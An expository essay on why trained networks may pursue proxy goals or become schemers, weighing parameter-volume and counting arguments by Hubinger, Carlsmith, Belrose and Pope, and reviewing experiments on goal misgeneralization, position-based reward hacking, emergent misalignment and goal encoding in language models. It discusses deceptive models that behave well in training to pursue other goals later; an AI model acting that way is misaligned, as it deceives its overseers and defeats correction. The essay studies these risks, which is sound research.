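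A few examples on which the two goals differ can supply this difference. Suppose the intended goal gives the correct action a probability of 90 percent in some situation, and the proxy gives it 10 percent. Each such example multiplies the odds in favor of the intended goal by 9, so four of them multiply the odds by 6,561. That outweighs the factor of 1,024 favoring the proxy, even if the other 999,999,996 examples fit both goals equally well.

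The same calculation works for Carlsmith's two limits, at one bit per parameter.

| Saving | Volume advantage | Loss per example that cancels it, with a million examples | With a billion examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10³ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 bits (pointer) | 10¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 999,999 bits (whole concept) | 10^301,000 | 0.7 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |

For an ideal learner with plenty of data, the number of parameters needed to point to a goal matters only when choosing between goals that fit the training data equally well. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner during training, and pointing to the corner takes fewer parameters than pointing to the cheese. Then no amount of this data will reduce the corner's advantage of 1,000 to 1.

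Hubinger assumes that his deceptive model behaves perfectly in training, so it is in the same position. A real deceptive model might not behave perfectly, and if its extra reasoning caused errors on even four examples like those above, it would lose a 10-bit advantage. Carlsmith suggests that the reasoning might also need its own parameters. With a billion examples, each additional effective parameter reduces the volume by a factor of about √n, or 15 bits, so one would cancel the 10-bit advantage and four would cancel the 50-bit advantage.

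### What makes a pointer cheap or expensive?

An efficient code gives the shortest addresses to the concepts used most often. It assigns about 10 bits to a concept that comes up once in a thousand uses, and 20 bits to one that comes up once in a million. The 10-bit proxy is therefore like a concept that the network uses a thousand times as often as the intended one. This fits the idea that prominence in training reduces the number of bits needed to specify a goal.

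Networks don't keep numbered lists of concepts, and Carlsmith cautions against relying on that picture. The slot might instead receive a weighted sum of 1,000 concept signals. It would then point to one concept if the weight on that concept's signal were large and the other 999 weights were near zero. These conditions may reduce the parameter volume by much more than 20 bits, but nearly all of that reduction is the same whichever concept the slot points to.

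A weighted sum also allows mixed goals. Suppose the slot multiplies the cheese signal by a and the corner signal by b, and the cheese is always in the corner during training. Every point on the line a + b = 1 then gives the same behavior in training, so a free direction connects the two goals. If a can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, only a tenth of this line has a above 0.9. Most of the volume belongs to networks that give weight to both signals, much like the mouse that headed for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others.

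Redirecting machinery that a network already has can take very few parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train 13 new numbers, totaling 208 bits, which adjusted its weights in fixed, partly random directions. The model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. When the researchers trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, the score reached only 83 percent. Larger models needed smaller changes to get most of the benefit, as we would expect if they already had more of the necessary machinery. The experiment changed how well a model used a skill, not what it pursued, so it supports only by analogy the idea that a few parameters can point existing machinery at a goal.

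A pointer needs more parameters when the network has no single concept for the intended goal. Human values may lack such a concept. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) selected 66 values from a list of 211 separate values in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models. They trained models on one value at a time and tested them in situations where two values called for different actions. Training on one value also changed how closely the models followed others.

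Written descriptions of the values barely predicted these side effects (correlation 0.05). Similarities between the models' internal signals when they applied the values predicted them much better (correlation 0.45). The 66 values are therefore distinct but partly related, and a pointer to what a model represents as "honesty" might include more than the word suggests.

If the intended goal did need 66 pointers of 20 bits each, listed in order of priority, it would take 1,320 bits to specify. A 10-bit proxy would then have about 10³⁹⁴ times the volume. But with a billion examples, an ideal learner would choose the intended goal if its loss were lower by just 9 × 10⁻⁷ nats per example. A complicated target therefore gives the proxy an overwhelming advantage when the two goals have equal loss, but detectable mistakes by the proxy can easily outweigh that advantage.

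### Which goal do networks learn when several fit?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. When no other object is present, "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to red crosses" all earn the same reward. Brown and Young then put pairs of other objects in the mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

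The agents' choices were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape tended to matter more than color. Crosses attracted the agents most strongly, and blackness had the least influence. Hubinger's talk describes an image classifier that learned from colored shapes and, unlike these agents, always went by color. Whether a goal is simple therefore seems to depend on the network and the task.

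The goal an agent learns also depends on the order of training. When Brown and Young trained agents on a second object, the agents kept some of their attraction to features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the second object's other feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order could significantly change what an agent ended up pursuing. An ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion from the same data in either order, so volume and fit can't fully explain this.

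Language models can also learn a proxy that fits every training example. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) used training questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the model learned to choose by position. "Choose A" is a much shorter rule than "choose the correct answer", but it may also be easier to reach in training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity.

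Reinforcement learning may even enlarge a small initial advantage. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a model that follows one of several fixed policies with adjustable probabilities. Suppose policies 1 and 2 earn the same reward r, the highest available, and the model follows them with probabilities w₁ and w₂. If R is the model's current average reward, gradient ascent changes their ratio at the rate

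d/dt log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r − R).

As long as the model sometimes follows a worse policy, r is greater than R, so the more common of the two tied policies keeps becoming more common relative to the other.

For example, suppose a model starts with a 20 percent probability of following the proxy policy, 10 percent for the intended policy, and 70 percent for a policy that earns nothing. By the time the useless policy has fallen to 1 percent, the proxy is about 14 times as likely as the intended policy, up from twice as likely at the start. A Bayesian learner would keep it at twice as likely. The proxy may start ahead because its pointer takes fewer parameters, or because of earlier training.

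A model's existing representations also seem to matter in fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They varied the learning schedule to look for solutions that fit one narrow dataset equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. The models' internal signals on the test questions before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned their answers would be afterward. This is consistent with the idea that some ways of generalizing take fewer parameters than others because of what the model already represents, though failing to find better solutions doesn't prove that they are rare.

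### When training can tell the goals apart

The calculation with four telling examples assumes an ideal learner, and real training needs many more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, and varied the share of mazes where it was elsewhere. With standard training, the agents pursued the corner until this share reached about 10 percent. In a similar task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, a share of about 1 percent was enough to stop the agents from pursuing the proxy.

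Part of the explanation is that standard training optimizes average reward and stops short of the maximum. An agent that goes to the corner in every maze loses at most 3 percent of the available reward if the cheese is elsewhere in 3 percent of the mazes. Training that stops within 5 percent of the maximum could therefore produce this agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that concentrate on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. All of these methods produced agents that sought the cheese even when only 1 percent of the original mazes placed it away from the corner. The most powerful version, which was given the best possible score for each maze, produced agents that avoided the proxy in every task at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Choosing examples that separate the goals can therefore matter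 much more than the difference in how many parameters the goals require.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* estimates λ for 25 agents in a simpler maze with no interior walls. The cheese was placed at random in 60 percent of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. The agents first moved up or left at random, with an average λ of about 28. They then followed the proxy, heading for the corner and collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, with a λ of about 126. Finally they showed the intended behavior, going straight to the cheese wherever it was, and λ rose to about 329.

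This gap of about 200 is far larger than the amount any pointer added in the earlier examples. By the rule in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, an ideal learner with a million episodes would prefer the corner policy as long as that policy lost less than about 0.0028 reward per episode, where the maximum is 1. The learner would abandon the proxy only after about 2,800 failures, or about 0.3 percent of episodes. That is much closer to the 1 to 10 percent that Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed than four examples in a billion is.

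But the gap can't come from the goal alone. An agent that always heads for the corner never has to move right or down, while one that seeks the cheese has to compare its position with the cheese's and be able to move in any direction. The corner agent probably needs fewer parameters mostly because its navigation is simpler, rather than because its destination is easier to specify. A proxy can therefore require far fewer parameters than the intended goal if it lets a network do without a planner, even if the two would take almost the same number to specify in a planner's goal slot.

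## What if the network has no separate place for a goal?

The odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of a 10-bit proxy came from comparing two networks that differed only in their goal slots, so everything else canceled. In a network without a goal slot, changing what the network pursues also changes how it pursues it, so nothing cancels. The two maze agents whose λ differed by about 200 are an example, because they navigated differently as well as having different destinations.

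### The case against goal slots

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize what they call goal realism, the view that a system's goal comes before its behavior and explains it. They prefer goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way to categorize patterns of behavior. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that different situations trigger, and people may find it convenient to describe the result as a goal. Belrose later said they had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

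They expect goal slots to be rare because flexibility makes a network less efficient. Quoting the AI researcher Beren Millidge, they argue that a network able to pursue any goal has to keep information irrelevant to its current goal and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. For example, a mouse that always seeks cheese doesn't need to know where the fountain is. They add that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules.

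Wentworth replied that a network trained as a whole can still turn out modular, as organisms did under evolution. This answers the objection about modules but not the one about added complexity. By the earlier break-even calculation, general machinery is favored only when there are enough different tasks. But a planner with one final destination still needs somewhere to put its intermediate destinations, so it might have a slot for subgoals while its final goal is built into the rest of the network.

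Belrose and Pope also doubt that an internal goal would have precise content. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots. Where nearly all such dots are flies, evolution cannot favor one aim over the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no fact about which one the frog is after. Evolution and training only have to produce the right behavior in situations that are likely to come up.

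That may resolve Fodor's puzzle, but the practical problem remains. The agent trained with cheese in the corner behaved correctly in its training mazes but went wrong when the cheese was moved. One commenter made a similar point about evolution, citing fertility rates of 0.78 in Korea and 1.0 in China.

### Counting goals

Belrose and Pope mainly criticize the counting argument for scheming, which Carlsmith had set out. According to this argument, far more goals can motivate a schemer than a model that isn't scheming, so there are "more" schemers and, other things equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith gave more weight to a looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility seriously until we know more about training.

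Belrose and Pope argue against this reasoning by showing that it leads to a false conclusion. Suppose a network is trained to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums. If the network trains on 992 pairs, about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right sum for all 992, and almost all of these functions fail on the other pairs. Judging by this count, the network should fail on the other pairs too, but networks trained on this task do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

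They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The answers differ because each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely. Similarly, giving equal weight to every goal, every function or every parameter setting can produce three different answers about schemers.

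### Adding up volumes

One commenter accepted much of the criticism of goal slots and simplicity arguments but called the attack on counting a strawman. The commenter argued that earlier writers could not have meant counting every function equally, since they had talked about complexity and bits. A defender of the post responded by quoting Hubinger's talk on deceptive alignment, where he introduces a counting argument by asking how many models there are of each type. The talk is easy to read as counting functions equally, but Hubinger said in his own comment that the counting arguments he endorses had always been about ways of implementing a function.

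Counting implementations gives the right answer for the addition example, because a shorter program leaves more bits free. Hubinger illustrates this with a learner that must fit points on a straight line. If a program for the line uses 100 bits and a program that stores each point uses 200, the line program has at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as many implementations, even if the longer program fills its spare bits with arbitrary answers elsewhere.

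Hubinger then applies the same method to goals. Let the simplest aligned objective take *a* bits. A deceptive model needs *l* bits to make its objective a long-term one and *b* more to settle which long-term objective it is. Each deceptive goal fills a fraction 2^−(l+b) of the space, but there are 2^b of them, so together they fill

2^b × 2^−(l+b) = 2^−l.

The aligned objective fills a fraction 2^−a of the volume. With *a* = 20, *l* = 12 and *b* = 15, its volume is 128 times that of any single deceptive objective, but the deceptive objectives together have 256 times its volume.

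In terms of degeneracy, the argument is that the parameters that determine which deceptive goal the network has are free, since every such goal leads to the same behavior in training. How much this matters depends on how the goals are arranged in parameter space. If changing one parameter continuously moves the network from one goal to another, that parameter drops out of the effective parameter count and λ falls by 1/2, which makes the volume about 1,000 times larger after a million examples. If the goals lie in separate basins, their volumes still add up, but the advantage doesn't grow with the data, and the local learning coefficient of any one basin doesn't reflect it.

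The sum should also include all the goals on both sides. A commenter pointed out that Hubinger's calculation allows only one objective that isn't deceptive. Other non-deceptive goals might differ from what the designers wanted but track the reward closely enough to earn just as much. In the example, 256 such goals of 20 bits each would make the two sides equal. Hubinger agreed that allowing only one non-deceptive objective was a simplification.

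Another comment's argument is closer to a count over real parameters. To do well in training, a network may have to compute many long-range predictions, but it needs only one signal that tracks reward almost perfectly. If a goal slot read a random combination of the network's signals, it would be far more likely to track some long-run outcome than reward. But training doesn't leave that combination random, and the example assumes that the network has a goal slot.

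Hubinger would be happy to count over actual network parameters but thinks nobody understands them well enough to do it. Belrose and Pope see no reason for conclusions about idealized programs to carry over to neural networks, and the unproved link between short programs and parameter volume is a gap in the argument. Wentworth, who proposed the volume argument for search, believes a sound version of the counting argument exists and relies on singular learning theory and the compactness of general-purpose search. But in the same discussion he conceded, with low confidence, that he doubted search was compact in the architectures of the time.

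A trait that takes up a small volume of parameter space before training can still be common afterward. In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a commenter argued that friendly systems would fill a vanishing share of the weight settings that produce a superintelligence, under almost any way of weighting those settings. The post's author replied that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily selects for legs. This is a good reply when the goals lead to different behavior in training, but it doesn't help against Hubinger's deceptive model, which by assumption behaves just as an aligned one would.

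### Not knowing the bias, and claiming to know it

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith separates two arguments that they treat alike. One starts from uncertainty about what training favors, while the other rests on the specific claims that training favors simplicity and that schemers can have simpler goals.

Carlsmith defends the first by imagining that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should give a good deal of weight to his having chosen a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but it isn't clear that this should change our minds about the restaurant.

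Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit shows that training has a strong bias, but this is evidence against schemers only if the same bias works against them. A schemer pursues one goal both in training and afterward, so it isn't obviously similar to a network that memorizes its training answers. If the bias that prevents overfitting is a preference for simplicity, this argument reduces to the second one.

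Belrose and Pope object that the second argument uses "simple" ambiguously. If it refers to having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then "simple" just means "likely" and explains nothing. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, likewise complains that people are often vague about what simplicity is and in what sense training selects for it. Measuring simplicity by parameter volume avoids the circularity, because one can in principle estimate the volume without knowing which network training will choose. Nobody has estimated it for a schemer and an honest model with the same behavior, so the claim is precise but still untested.

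Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about what training favors would quickly outweigh any count, and his critics largely agree. The count matters only while that evidence is missing.

### A goal spread over a hundred rules

Both of these arguments treat the goal as one choice, but a collection of heuristics has no such choice. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a mouse has 100 rules, each of which fires in 1 percent of mazes, and the cheese is always in the corner during training. Each rule could lead to either the corner or the cheese, and the cheese version takes one more bit. A second mouse has a planner with a goal slot, where "cheese" also takes one more bit than "corner".

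If a learner samples by volume, each choice has a two-in-three chance of being "corner". That choice occurs once in the planner and 100 times in the rules.

| Outcome | Planner with a goal slot | 100 separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Always seeks the corner | 67 percent | About 2 in 10¹⁸ |
| Always seeks the cheese | 33 percent | About 2 in 10⁴⁸ |
| Seeks the corner in some mazes and the cheese in others | 0 | Almost certain |

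A typical mouse of the second kind would have about 67 corner rules and 33 cheese rules. A full set of cheese rules still takes 100 bits more than a full set of corner rules, but this figure predicts very little, because mixtures have nearly all the volume.

The rules are also harder to correct. Four mazes with the cheese outside the corner were enough to outweigh a 10-bit advantage for the planner, but with the rules, each such maze is evidence only about the rule that fires in it. If training includes 400 of these mazes at random, each rule fires in four on average, but about two of the 100 rules fire in none and can stay as they were. For a rule that fires in one maze out of 10,000, training would need about 40,000 of these mazes to include four that trigger it. Good behavior in the tested mazes is therefore little evidence about the rules that those mazes don't trigger.

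Rules in a real network would share parts. If 30 of 100 rules take their direction from the same internal signal, correcting that signal redirects all 30. If all 100 do, the signal functions as a separate place for the goal. Separability is therefore a matter of degree, and a reasonable measure of it is how much of the behavior one small change can redirect.

This gives Belrose and Pope a stronger point against counting than their addition example does. Suppose each of the 100 rules is equally likely to serve any of 1,000 goals, independently of the others. The chance that they all serve the same goal is 10⁻²⁹⁷. A long-term scheme needs its parts to work together, so without a slot for the goal, having many possible goals makes a coherent schemer less likely. Training could supply some of this coherence, because a mouse wastes time when its rules conflict, but it can only remove conflicts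 that arise during training.

### Planners with learned preferences

Many systems would fall between these two mice. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital planner that prompts a language model for N plans, uses a classifier to estimate the odds that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. The classifier looks like a goal slot, since someone could replace it with one that predicts, say, the length of the patient's stay, but the plans would still come from the language model.

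The classifier's influence is limited, because picking the best of N proposals makes any particular plan at most N times as likely as it was under the language model alone. With 1,000 proposals, the objective contributes at most about 10 bits, and a plan that the model proposes once in a billion tries has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being picked. Most of what the system does then depends on the language model's habits, which are spread over all its weights.

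The limit loosens as N grows. Belrose and Pope expect that even a huge N would only turn up plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly, not ingenious schemes to avoid lawsuits. They base this on how the extremes of trained classifiers usually look and did not test it on a planner. They also concede that a real learned optimizer would probably not draw N plans at random, and a search that improves its plans step by step could end up with plans much less like those the language model usually produces.

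A dispute about AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, raises the same issue. AlphaZero combines a search through possible moves with a network that estimates how good the resulting positions are. In the comments on his *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner argued that the trained system might pursue something that had merely correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces, since most of its power doesn't come from searching on the reward directly. A reader replied that such a program does maximize its reward, because a deep enough search reaches the end of the game and corrects any errors in the estimates.

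Which of them is right depends on how many moves ahead the program searches. Suppose its estimates overvalue captures, and taking a certain piece leads to checkmate against it six moves later. The program takes the piece if it searches four moves ahead but declines it if it searches eight. Its weights are the same in both cases, yet it behaves as if it had different goals. We therefore can't infer from the number of parameters in the evaluating network what it takes to make the whole system pursue winning.

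Humans may be another intermediate case. Carlsmith notes that he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and that he explicitly represents that goal. A commenter added that a person's brain may have no neat slot for a goal, but that some changes to it would still leave the person coherently pursuing something else.

### Finding a goal and changing it

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about what goal an agent has. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Each possibility defines a slightly different goal and could take a different number of parameters. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model of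 the agent fits. This objection seems manageable for parameter volume. We can fix a set of test mazes and measure how much of parameter space gives networks that reach the cheese in all of them. The result depends on the mazes, but it is a definite number once we have chosen them.

Recent experiments on language models have found goals in a form that researchers can move around. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model with 32 billion parameters lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads whose outputs carry the next subtask. When they copied these outputs into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model carried out at least part of the same subtask there in up to 96 percent of cases, using code that suited the new language. The signal was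 also readable before the model began the subtask. Three tokens ahead, the model could turn it into a correct description more than 90 percent of the time. (Another language model judged both results and gave credit for partial matches.)

The model also keeps the information outside what looks like a goal slot. Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented about 93 percent of the heads in the upper layers from attending to the description of the subtask, leaving only the 122, and the model still did most of its work correctly. When they instead blocked only the 122, performance again held up. It fell sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250. The 122 heads were thus enough to carry the goal but weren't necessary for it. Deleting an unwanted goal from the most obvious place could easily leave a working copy elsewhere.

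The signal lasted while the model wrote the code for a subtask, although a transformer can't carry an internal state forward indefinitely. The researchers propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with what it has written so far. Their evidence is that when they changed what the heads read from the task description halfway through a subtask, the model switched to a different one.

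Other evidence is less complete. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that navigates a grid. Its internal signals contained a rough map showing approximately where it and the goal were, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. After the model reasoned in writing, the signals contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. *RealControlBench* (2026) cites work in which removing features linked to bias reduced a model's demographic stereotypes but largely preserved its ability to recognize demographic groups. So a tendency can sometimes be separated from the knowledge it draws on, though a stereotype is not much like a goal.

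An edit to a plan can look like an edit to a goal. When Bush and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's plan to make it take a longer route, the agent was still trying to get the boxes onto the same targets.

In the coding model, the grid agent and the Sokoban agent, the goal came from the input. The weights needed only a way to read a goal and act on it, and the same mechanism worked for every goal of that type. These experiments make goal slots more plausible than Belrose and Pope suggested in 2024, at least for goals that change from one task to the next. They don't show how a network stores a goal that it was never given in words or on a board, and the worry about proxies and schemers is mostly about such goals.
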